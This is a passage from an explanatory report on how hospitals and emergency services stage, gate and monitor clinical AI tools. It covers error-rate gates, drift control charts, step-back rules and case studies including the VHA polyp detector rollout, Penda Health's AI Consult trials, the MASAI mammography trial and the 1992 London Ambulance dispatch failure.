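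The number of cases to check before each stage depends on how many people that stage will expose to the tool's errors. If the tool makes a serious error in 1% of cases, a small group using it on 300 cases will encounter about three, with a second person there to catch them. In a hospital with 50,000 cases a year, there would be about 500. So 300 cases without a serious error might be enough to let the first operators see the advice, while wider use should require about 3,000. If an expert needs five minutes to check each case, this takes 25 hours for the first stage and 250 for wider use.

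The cases also have to be ones in which the error could occur. A tool can miss sepsis only in a patient who has it. About 6.6% of the Michigan hospitalisations in the first Epic study involved sepsis, so collecting 300 sepsis cases would take about 4,500 hospitalisations. Likewise, if only 15 of 300 error-free calls came from children, a transcription tool's error rate for children could still be as high as 18%.

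Good tools often fail a test that allows no errors. A tool with a true error rate of 0.03%, less than a third of the 0.1% limit, has only a 41% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. Allowing one error in about 4,750 cases gives the same assurance and lets that tool pass 58% of the time. The team has to choose between these rules before it starts. If it plans 3,000 cases and extends the test to 4,750 after seeing one error, a tool right at the limit will pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%.

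Utah has used a numerical gate for an AI system that renews prescriptions. The system is meant to work without a doctor, so it isn't an AI assistant, but the gate works the same way as it would for one. Fortune (2026) reports that a doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication before the AI can handle that category independently. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a different rule, in which the first 250 patients are reviewed in real time and the next 1,000 retrospectively.

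Even after 250 cases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. A gate also needs a limit on the number of disagreements. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended in the first five months. Whether 91% is good enough depends on what was wrong with the rest, and a limit is much easier to agree on before anyone has seen the figure.

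### How slowly a decline appears

A tool that passes every gate can still get worse later. Suppose a hospital's tool is used on 20 scans a month that show a bleed. If its sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, falls from 90% to 80%, the average number of missed bleeds rises from two a month to four. The count also varies by chance from month to month, so the hospital has to decide how many misses should set off an alarm.

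| Misses in a month that set off the alarm | Months with a false alarm at 90% | Months in which the alarm catches a fall to 80% | Average wait after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 13% | 59% | 1.7 months |
| 5 or more | 4% | 37% | 2.7 months |
| 6 or more | 1% | 20% | 5.1 months |

With the alarm set at five, the hospital gets a false alarm about once every two years. After the fall, the alarm takes nearly three months on average to sound. In that time the tool misses about 11 true cases, compared with about five if there had been no fall.

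All this assumes that staff find every miss. If they find only half, an alarm set at five known misses goes off in only 4% of months after the fall, and the average wait is nearly two years. Setting the alarm at three would bring the wait back to about three months, but would cause false alarms in about 8% of months. However, few hospitals know what share of misses they find.

A cumulative sum control chart, as used in the Japanese colonoscopy study, makes better use of the same counts. Each month, the hospital adds the number of misses to a running total and subtracts three, resetting the total to zero if it falls below that. The hospital investigates if the total reaches three. Three months in a row with four misses each would set off this alarm, but not the alarm at five misses. The chart gives a false alarm about once every four years instead of every two, and it still detects the fall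 after 3.3 months on average. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes similar charts for tracking how often clinicians disagree with an AI model that checks another model's output.

Pooling cases helps even more. If five such hospitals use the same tool and combine their counts, they have 100 true cases a month. An alarm set at 16 misses has the same 4% false-alarm rate but catches the fall in 87% of months. This works if the cause affects all five hospitals, such as a vendor's update. If the cause is one hospital's new scanner, the other four hospitals' cases will make the fall harder to detect, so each hospital should also keep its own chart.

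### Monitoring in routine use

Most misses come to light only if someone looks for them. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that an AI tool has called normal. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often the tool misses something, but it finds individual misses slowly. Suppose the tool leaves 1,900 scans unflagged each month, two of which show a bleed. A radiologist who rereads a tenth of them will find a missed bleed about once every five months, so it makes sense to also review patients who came back within a week and scans that the tool scored just below its threshold. The hospital should count the misses found in these extra reviews separately, since they can't give an overall error rate.

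Software can reduce the labour of checking an imaging tool's predictions. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with the tool's predictions. But the language model can also make mistakes, and the reports aren't fully independent of the tool if the radiologists saw its marks before writing them.

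The override rate, which is how often operators reject the tool's advice, is easy to collect but hard to interpret. The tool in the earlier example is right in 90% of cases. Operators follow 95% of its right advice and catch 40% of its wrong advice, so they override it in 8.5% of cases (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%). If the rate falls to 5.8%, they may have learned to follow 98% of the right advice while catching as many errors as before, which raises the combined accuracy of operator and tool from 89.5% to 92.2%. Or they may still follow 95% of the right advice but have stopped checking carefully and catch only 13% of the errors, which lowers their combined accuracy to 86.8%. The rate can also fall because the tool has improved or the cases have become easier.

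The organisation can tell these apart by having experts check a sample of the advice operators accepted, or by inserting test cases with known errors where that is safe. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends breaking override rates down by specialty, ward and seniority. If senior doctors override most alerts and junior doctors accept most of them, the juniors may need training, or the alerts may be of little use to experts.

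Monitoring also includes regular tests of operators with the tool off. If those results fall, expansion should wait, even if results with the tool on look good. Incident reports can describe a kind of failure that nobody had thought to count. But people report few of the problems that occur with medical devices, so a month with few reports is weak evidence that the tool is working safely.

Many hospitals do much less than this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of hospitals in a national US sample monitored their AI tools after launch in 2024, but most of those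 had no continuous check for drift. A fall from 90% to 80% could therefore go unnoticed in many hospitals for a long time.

### When to step back

An organisation should write down its conditions for stepping back before launch, when nobody has yet come to depend on the tool. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* suggests triggers for a tool that grades prostate biopsies, including a rise in missed cancers and a decline after a change of scanner, stain or model. The response need not be all or nothing. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal, depending on the risk. A set of rules for a hospital might look like this:

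| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| The tool contributes to a death or serious injury | Hides the output the same day and reviews similar cases |
| The control chart crosses its limit | Has experts check recent cases within a week, and returns to silent mode if they confirm a decline |
| One group of patients has many more errors than the rest | Stops showing the output for that group |
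| Operators catch too few test errors | Repeats the failure practice and puts a second person back on their cases |
| Operators' unaided results fall below the earlier baseline | Adds practice and delays any expansion |

Returning the tool to silent mode is often better than switching it off, because the hospital can keep collecting its output and see whether a repair has worked. Each rule also needs a named person who can act on it at night or at the weekend without waiting for a committee.

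Stepping back is safe only if the fallback works. If a call centre has cut a shift from ten people to eight because its transcription tool saves time, the eight may not cope without it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* similarly points out that disabling an AI model that blocks unsafe output may remove a safeguard, and recommends verifying the fallback before release. A simple way to do this is to require an outage drill before wider use, with as many staff as would really be on shift.

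### After an update

An organisation also has to decide how far back to go when the tool changes. Vendors release updates, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that organisations also rewrite their instructions to a language model and that the documents it draws on change. Repeating all five stages every time would be impractical, so it is sensible to repeat only those that test what has changed.

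| Change | Stages to repeat |
|---|---|
| New underlying model | Past data, silent mode and a small group, with new training on its weaknesses |
| New alert threshold | Past data, then a small group if the number of alerts changes much |
| New scanner, telephone system or file format | Silent mode at the affected site |
| New screen layout or wording, same model | A small group only |
| New site or type of patient | Silent mode there, then a small group |

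Silent mode cannot test a change of layout, because the model's output stays the same and only the operator's response may differ. But a new file format can break a tool without changing anything the operator sees on screen, as nearly happened in Toronto.

When a vendor replaces the model, the organisation can run the new version silently alongside the old one. If the two agree on 97% of 3,000 cases, experts need to check only the 90 where the versions differ to find out which is better. This comparison doesn't reveal errors that both versions make, but the update has not made those worse.

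An organisation can do none of this unless it knows when the model has changed. The hospital imaging platform in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) records the model version with every output, and every model's label gives the date of its last validation. A buyer of a commercial tool can ask for the same in the contract, along with notice before each update and the right to delay it.

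### The case against long staging

Delay also harms people, though nobody can identify which ones. If a polyp detector adds 4.9 percentage points to the adenoma detection rate, as in the American veterans' hospitals, a hospital that does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and waits six months will miss adenomas in about 25 more patients. If the pneumonia tool reduced deaths as much as the results of its rollout suggested, each month of waiting at the last hospitals may have led to more deaths.

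A trial can also outlast the version of the tool it tests. The Dutch nursing-home trial ran for two years. A British stepped-wedge trial of emergency surgery that Hemming and colleagues describe was to bring in 90 hospitals in groups, one every five weeks, which takes more than a year. A vendor may replace a language model several times in that period, and the result would then apply to a version that is no longer sold.

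These are good reasons to design the stages differently, but weaker reasons to skip them. A hospital loses nothing by waiting for a tool that turns out to be useless or harmful, and nobody knows before the trial whether the tool will help. Randomizing the order in which departments start need not cause any delay either. If trainers can prepare only one department a month, the departments have to start at different times anyway, and drawing lots for the order takes almost no effort.

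Researchers can also plan for model updates. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* describes a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues to let developers update a model during a trial, under the trial's rules and with continuous monitoring. The trial then tests a way of working, including how the organisation checks new versions, so its result can still apply after the model changes. But averaging results across versions can hide a bad one, so each version still has to pass its own gate.

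Whether more stages are worth the delay depends mostly on what happens when the tool is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reviews AI that identifies anatomy during gallbladder surgery, and argues that the evidence should be stronger the closer the output comes to an irreversible action. A surgeon who cuts the wrong duct can't undo it, and such injuries are so rare that only long surveillance at many hospitals could show whether the tool prevents them. *Implementing AI in Healthcare*, guidance from the digital medicine society DiMe, recommends launching to everyone at once only when the tool is simple to integrate and urgently needed, and the organisation is well prepared.

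Some stages can be short without losing much. A call centre can replay 300 recordings and check the transcripts in about a week, so silent mode for a transcription tool need not take months. A longer silent mode for a polyp detector would add little unless a second doctor re-examined some of the patients, because missed growths can take years to be discovered.

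## What have hospitals learned from bringing in AI tools?

In 2022, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, wanted polyp detectors for its colonoscopy units but could not afford them for every site. According to MedPath, a website that lists clinical trials, it gave the devices to randomly selected medical centres. The centres without devices gave the VHA a comparison group, which most hospitals that introduce an AI tool don't have.

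### Polyp detectors in the veterans' hospitals

Dominitz and colleagues compared adenoma detection rates in more than 334,000 colonoscopies by 816 endoscopists. Between October 2022 and February 2023, 42 facilities received GI Genius, a detector made by Medtronic. Another 97 did not, and the researchers assigned each of those a random date to divide its results into before and after.

| Facilities | Before | After | Change |
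|---|---|---|---|
| 42 with the detector | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 points |
| 97 without it | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 points |

The two changes differ by 4.9 points. This difference measures the effect of having the detector in the room, whether or not the doctor switched it on, which is the effect a buyer needs to know.

The selection may not have been entirely random. According to a summary of a presentation by Dominitz, the agency gave priority to sites with low detection rates. If so, some of the gain could be regression to the mean. But the 42 sites started only 1.1 points below the others, so regression could probably explain at most about one point of the 4.9-point gain.

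The comparison group was most useful for judging the weaker doctors. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that 55% of endoscopists who started below a detection rate of 40% reached that level after the detector arrived. At facilities without the detector, 20% of those who started below 40% did. Without a comparison group, a hospital would have credited the tool with all of the improvement.

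Many of the doctors did not notice the benefit. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that, of 124 surveyed doctors who had the detector, 40% saw no effect on their detection rate and 46% saw a slight improvement. Half thought it gave too many false alarms, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. The false alarms don't seem to have led doctors to remove more harmless tissue, and the time they spent inspecting the bowel did not change measurably.

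It is still unknown whether the detector prevents cancer. The researchers had no data on polyp size, and doctors with the detector did not find more cancers or sessile serrated lesions, another type of growth that can become cancerous. In an earlier trial by Repici and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the extra adenomas were mostly small.

Other hospitals may not get the same result. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026) describes a randomised trial in German outpatient centres where experienced doctors found about as many adenomas without AI as with it, though the trial could have missed a small effect. Results may differ partly because some doctors stop using the tool. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that most of those late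 in their careers had given it up because the false alarms distracted them. The paper suggests that early-career doctors should practise both with and without the detector, while older colleagues may need training that makes the alerts less burdensome. This advice is reasonable, but 13 interviews are weak evidence for training doctors differently by career stage, and in the VHA's much larger study the benefit did not vary with years of experience.

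It is harder to establish how the VHA trained its doctors to use the detector than how their detection rates changed. The effect on trainees is also unknown. Calafiore quotes an editorial, published alongside the study, that raises the concern that the detector could become a crutch, hiding a trainee's lack of skill until someone takes it away. The editorial also questions whether and when trainees should have it. Speaking to GI & Hepatology News, Dominitz similarly asked whether trainees will learn to look for green boxes instead of polyps. The study did not test doctors from the equipped sites with the detector off, so its results can't show whether this happens.

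Based on the results and the survey, the VHA decided to equip all its facilities with the detector. They perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year, so if the 4.9-point increase holds everywhere, doctors will find adenomas in nearly 12,000 more patients annually. The VHA now records when doctors use the detector and tracks cancers that appear after a colonoscopy. But it no longer has a group of hospitals without the detector to compare with, so any effect on cancer will be harder to prove. A large randomised trial in Europe may settle that question.

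### A second pair of eyes in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice, and often has no specialist to ask. In February 2024, Penda gave its clinical officers a language model that commented on a patient's record when they clicked a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

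Penda therefore rebuilt the tool, called AI Consult, so that nobody had to ask for it. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the new version runs whenever the clinician finishes one part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on to the next. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem. The clinician can open or ignore a yellow bell, but a red alert interrupts the visit until the clinician acknowledges it. The clinician still decides what to do.

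Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. An early version had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Another fault made each acknowledged alert trigger a new one. Penda also had to make the tool less strict about incomplete patient histories, because its clinicians could not have recorded everything the model required.

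From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in the background with its alerts hidden. Clinicians had some training at the start, but at the end of the first month those who could see the red alerts were leaving them unresolved almost as often as those who could not. Penda's managers checked the alerts, found most of them sound, and began coaching. They chose a respected colleague at each clinic to help the others, discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell to about 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts, compared with 40% among those who could not.

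Independent doctors who did not know which clinicians had AI Consult rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows how much less often they found errors when the clinician had the tool.

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 16.7% fewer | 31.8% fewer |
| Tests ordered | 13.8% fewer | 10.3% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer | 16.0% fewer |
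| Treatment | 4.3% fewer | 12.7% fewer |

Coaching probably helped, but it was not the only change. During the first month, Penda also made the tool faster and rewrote its instructions, and clinicians were getting used to it. The uncertainty ranges for the two periods also overlap. To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda would have had to coach only some of the clinicians who had the tool.

The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, which is still a high rate. Some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care, because the raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end). Two raters who judged the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

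The raters found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's last verdict on the treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. Coaching staff to clear red alerts makes sense given these figures, but clinicians also need to know how often treatment errors remain after a green verdict.

Over the weeks, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, while the other group's share stayed between 45% and 50%. The researchers take this as a sign that clinicians were learning. That is encouraging given the fear of deskilling, but the scores came from AI Consult itself, and clinicians may partly have learned to write in ways that avoid red alerts. The researchers did not test how clinicians performed with the tool switched off.

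Two patients died in cases that staff reported as safety concerns. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the silent-mode group and could not see the several red alerts AI Consult had produced. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had the tool, but this happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. Penda's reviewers thought correct use of the tool could have prevented both deaths, and they found no case in which its advice had caused harm. The first death illustrates the ethical problem with silent mode, and the second shows that a hospital has to test whether alerts appear on the screen as well as whether they are right.

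### The later trial

OpenAI, which makes the GPT-4o model that AI Consult uses, paid for that study and helped to analyse it. A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), had other funders and a more demanding measure, treatment failure. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool from April to July 2025, and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failure meant, for example, that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or died.

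The outcome occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of those in the other group. These results suggest that the trial ruled out a large benefit in the first two weeks but not a small one.

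The new trial was too small to detect a small difference. The researchers had planned for a tool that would halve treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from advice on mostly minor illnesses. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. The new trial also began in the same network four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may have just spent ten weeks with AI Consult. Anything they had learned from it would shrink the difference between the groups.

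A panel of Kenyan family physicians again gave higher ratings to the notes of clinicians who had the tool. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in 28% of the cases. This looks like substantial under-reliance, which may partly explain why patients did no better. The trial added no incentives to use the tool because it aimed to keep conditions close to ordinary practice.

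The tool cost about four cents per patient, and clinicians who had it spent 15 cents less on antibiotics. The first study had found that it lengthened a typical visit from 13.0 to 16.4 minutes, but in the trial the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. No serious harm was traceable to the tool's advice, though the trial was too small to reliably detect rare harms.

### One radiologist instead of two

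In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could be used to decide which mammograms need both. The software gave each mammogram a risk score, sent low-scoring ones to a single radiologist and the rest to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Researchers at Lund University randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this system or to the usual double reading.

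*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial's interim safety analysis, which covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists using AI detected at least as many cancers as before, with no increase in false positives. In the full trial, they detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%.

The latest results concern interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next and include some that radiologists missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the new system if they could show that it did not raise the rate by more than 20%. It narrowly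 met that standard, since the upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to an 18% increase.

The trial gives good evidence that one radiologist with AI can safely replace two for many mammograms. It does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the difference could easily be chance. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, nevertheless put a "12% reduction" in the headline of *MASAI RCT* (2026). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also presents the results as fewer interval cancers, with 82 in the AI group against 93 in the other.

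In the trial, which had about 53,000 women in each group, radiologists using AI found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next one. Radiologists might have found many of the other 60 or so at the next screening, in which case AI gave those women an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused illness, in which case those women had treatment they did not need. The trial did not measure this overdiagnosis, or deaths from breast cancer. The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% does not show how many of the extra cancers were dangerous, because every extra cancer found at screening raises that figure.

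MASAI is still important evidence to set against experiments such as the one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. Some of the Swedish radiologists were probably misled too, but across a whole screening programme the AI did more good than harm on everything the researchers measured.

Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says hospitals have to do little more than connect the software to their existing systems, and many Swedish regions have started. A hospital that uses the 44% saving to employ fewer radiologists would also need a fallback other than double reading.

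### Eighteen features in one month

Parkview Health, a hospital group in Indiana, moved much faster. It introduced an AI scribe everywhere in early 2025, and that October it released 18 generative AI features in its Epic records system to all its providers in clinics, emergency departments and wards. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI pilot era is over for health systems*, Mark Mabus, the doctor in charge of Parkview's clinical software, compares the launch to switching on a new records system. Parkview trained staff department by department, and its software specialists cut back their routine work to help people on site.

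Usage rose from about 60,000 tokens a month to 2 million by the end of October and 3 million by January 2026. A token is a short piece of text, so 3 million would be a little over 2 million words. That seems very little for a whole hospital group, so Parkview may be counting something else. The figure measures how much staff use the features, not whether patients benefit. Mabus also says about a third of providers use the tools heavily, a third occasionally and a third hardly at all. Parkview plans more training for the last two groups, some of it one to one.

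Parkview could find out why some staff don't use the AI features before giving them more training. Some may not know how to use the features, but others may have tried them and found them unhelpful, as the late-career endoscopists in Canada did. Parkview also introduced 18 features together without a comparison group, so it would be difficult to trace a rise or fall in errors to any one of them. A steering committee now handles problems and watches for bias and drift.

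Duke Health, in North Carolina, first runs some tools in silent mode, in what it calls shadow trials. Digital Health Insights' *5 practical steps to successful clinical AI deployment* (2026) reports that Duke assesses tools centrally but lets each facility decide whether to adopt them. Duke's leaders persuaded doctors to use a model that predicts HIV risk by showing them patients the model had found and the usual criteria would have missed. This is a reasonable way to get doctors' attention, but a balanced demonstration would also include patients the model missed.

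NYU Langone, in New York, similarly runs a tool in the background for months before a small group of senior doctors sees its alerts, according to its informatics chief, Paul Testa, in TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*. Testa also says that doctors dismissed fewer alerts once the screen showed which factors had produced them. Whether that was an improvement depends on how many of the alerts were right.

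Vanderbilt's strength is managing AI tools after they launch. Digital Health Insights reports that the medical center monitors more than 300 live models on a dashboard that flags bias and drift. If each model's alarm went off falsely in 4% of months, staff would have about 12 false alarms to investigate every month. Vanderbilt also lets clinicians practise in a simulated records system and places experienced users beside them on the first day. Colin Walsh, a professor there, told TechTarget that simulation can't reproduce real work, because people in a simulation have an hour set aside and no pager going off.

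Duke and Vanderbilt follow the stages and gates described earlier more closely than Parkview does. That does not prove their patients are safer, because none of the three has a published comparison like the VHA's. Parkview's approach is easier to defend for a tool that drafts routine letters than for one that suggests diagnoses.

### Whose word is it?

The better-supported claims tend to be the more modest ones.

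| Claim | Who measured it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Polyp detector adds 4.9 points | The VHA, which bought it | 97 facilities without it |
| AI Consult cuts treatment errors by 13% | Penda and OpenAI, using outside raters | Colleagues without it |
| AI Consult has no clear effect on treatment failure | Researchers with Gates Foundation funding, including Penda staff | Colleagues without it |
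| AI reading is no worse for interval cancers | Lund University, with public and charity funding | Double reading |
| Parkview's staff use 3 million tokens a month | Parkview | Its own earlier use |
| Allegheny General Hospital saves 50 minutes per nurse per shift | The hospital | Not stated |

Claims from interested parties can still be sound. The VHA had reason to hope that its purchase would work, but it chose a study design that could have shown otherwise. Penda and OpenAI used a comparison group and published unfavorable results, including the deaths and the lack of a clear benefit to patients. However, the study did not compare different models, so OpenAI's summary goes beyond the evidence when it concludes that model quality is no longer what limits results.

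In the three rollouts with comparison groups, the tool improved what staff did or recorded, but its effect on patients' health remained uncertain or unmeasured, partly because deaths and advanced cancers are rare and slow to appear. None of the three studies later tested staff without the tool, so the largest studies of AI in hospitals provide almost no evidence about deskilling.

### What US rules ask

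In the United States, the duties on makers depend on what their software does. Under a 2016 law, software for health professionals is not regulated as a medical device if it meets certain conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it made more permissive in January 2026. The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that offers only one recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

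A polyp detector counts as a medical device because it analyses video, and MedTech Dive notes that the FDA authorised one, GI Genius, in 2021. A tool like AI Consult, which reads typed notes and gives reasons for its alerts, might not be regulated as a device if it were sold in the United States. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, according to Agweyu and colleagues.

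The condition about independent review relies on the clinician to catch the software's errors. But Skitka's experiment showed that people don't always check, even when they can. A hospital that buys exempt software should therefore expect to do more of the testing itself.

The FDA's guidance is for the makers of AI tools. For hospitals, the nearest thing to a national standard is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (September 2025). The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published it with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It asks hospitals to put someone in charge of AI, protect patients' data, check tools for risk and bias, monitor them after launch, train staff for their roles and report safety problems confidentially. It is voluntary and sets no error rate at which a hospital should stop using a tool.

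Its advice on reporting is still worth following. Penda had let any staff member report a safety concern since 2020, five years before it tested AI Consult, and it stored every alert, including those clinicians could not see. Its reviewers could therefore compare each death with what the tool had flagged at the time.

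## How have emergency services brought AI into call-taking and dispatch?

A hospital can try a tool on one ward, but an ambulance service usually runs its calls and vehicles through one control room, so a fault there can affect a whole city. This happened in 1992, when the London Ambulance Service's new dispatch software failed. The software did not use AI, but it took over choosing which ambulance to send, a decision that AI tools now advise on. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes what went wrong.

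The service had planned to launch the complete system on 8 January 1992, but the software wasn't ready. Instead, call-takers began entering calls on the computer while printers produced paper copies and staff still chose the ambulances. Over the next nine months, managers added vehicle tracking and electronic messages to crews, one part of the city at a time. These trials exposed many faults, such as software that failed to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet and sometimes missed the nearest free ambulance.

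At 7 a.m. on Monday 26 October, the service switched all of London to the complete system. Managers had rearranged the control room, removed the paper records and told staff to send only the ambulances the computer proposed. The service's own list still had 81 unsolved problems, two of which it had classed as causing severe degradation.

At first, calls were few and staff could cope with the computer's mistakes. As calls increased, the computer lost track of more vehicles. It sent several ambulances to some incidents and distant ones to others. Each discrepancy produced a message for staff to resolve. Messages piled up until older ones scrolled off the screen, and the growing queue slowed the software. People whose ambulance had not come rang again, and the average time to answer the phone peaked at around ten minutes. At one stage, staff cleared the queue to speed things up, which probably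 left more incidents without an ambulance. Some ambulances took several hours to arrive, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*. On the afternoon of 27 October, the service went back to its earlier mix of computer and paper.

The inquiry found that the service had carried fewer patients than usual on both days, and that the computer had mostly worked as its designers intended. But the design needed almost perfect information about where every ambulance was and what it was doing. During the trials, staff had used paper records and radio conversations to correct bad information. The launch removed both, so nine months of trials had not tested the system in the form London launched. The inquiry lists eight changes that the service made at the same time that morning.

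London introduced its dispatch system in stages but set no conditions for moving from one stage to the next. The inquiry said a properly phased introduction would have delayed each phase until everyone had confidence in the one before.

A second failure came shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, when the computer froze. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that used up a little memory every time an ambulance went out. The backup server did not take over, and nobody had tested it with the printers the service had added as a stopgap. Staff listened to the call recordings to check that they had lost no calls, then worked entirely on paper. They managed because the hour was quiet and they still knew how to work that way.

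Training had also been poor. Much of it took place so long before the launch that staff forgot what they had learned, and the software kept changing in the meantime. Trainers taught control-room staff and ambulance crews separately, so neither group understood how its own entries affected the other. The inquiry recommended retraining staff and introducing the system in stages. It also noted that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death, although several news outlets had alleged such deaths.

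### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Dispatchers are free to ignore AI tools, which creates a problem that London's software did not. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs that someone's heart had stopped. A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can tell the caller how to do chest compressions until the ambulance arrives. Every second, the model estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. When the estimate passed a threshold, the software randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it.

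The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019, and the main analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the alert typically appeared 20 seconds earlier.

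Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not following the alerts, and say they should have given dispatchers more training. Dispatchers did miss 22 arrests with an alert on the screen. But the trial also left little room for improvement, because it included only calls that the model had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests in these calls without an alert, compared with 77.5% of the arrests in all the calls that the model processed. Even if they had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by at most 9.5 percentage points, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with the alerts doing anything from slight harm to preventing most of the remaining misses.

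Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, since about 82% of those assigned to their screens were false. The whole centre would have seen about five alerts a day, roughly one of them real, so each dispatcher had little chance to learn when to trust them. If dispatchers had followed every alert during the trial period, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each extra arrest. The extra arrests recognised may justify the extra ambulances, but an ambulance service should decide this in advance instead of leaving it to each dispatcher during a call.

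The model missed 15% of cardiac arrests. A later analysis by Blomberg's team linked such misses to misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who said the patient was breathing normally, and language barriers (described in Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*). These probably mislead dispatchers too, so the model may help least with the calls they find hardest.

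### The next free ambulance in Sweden

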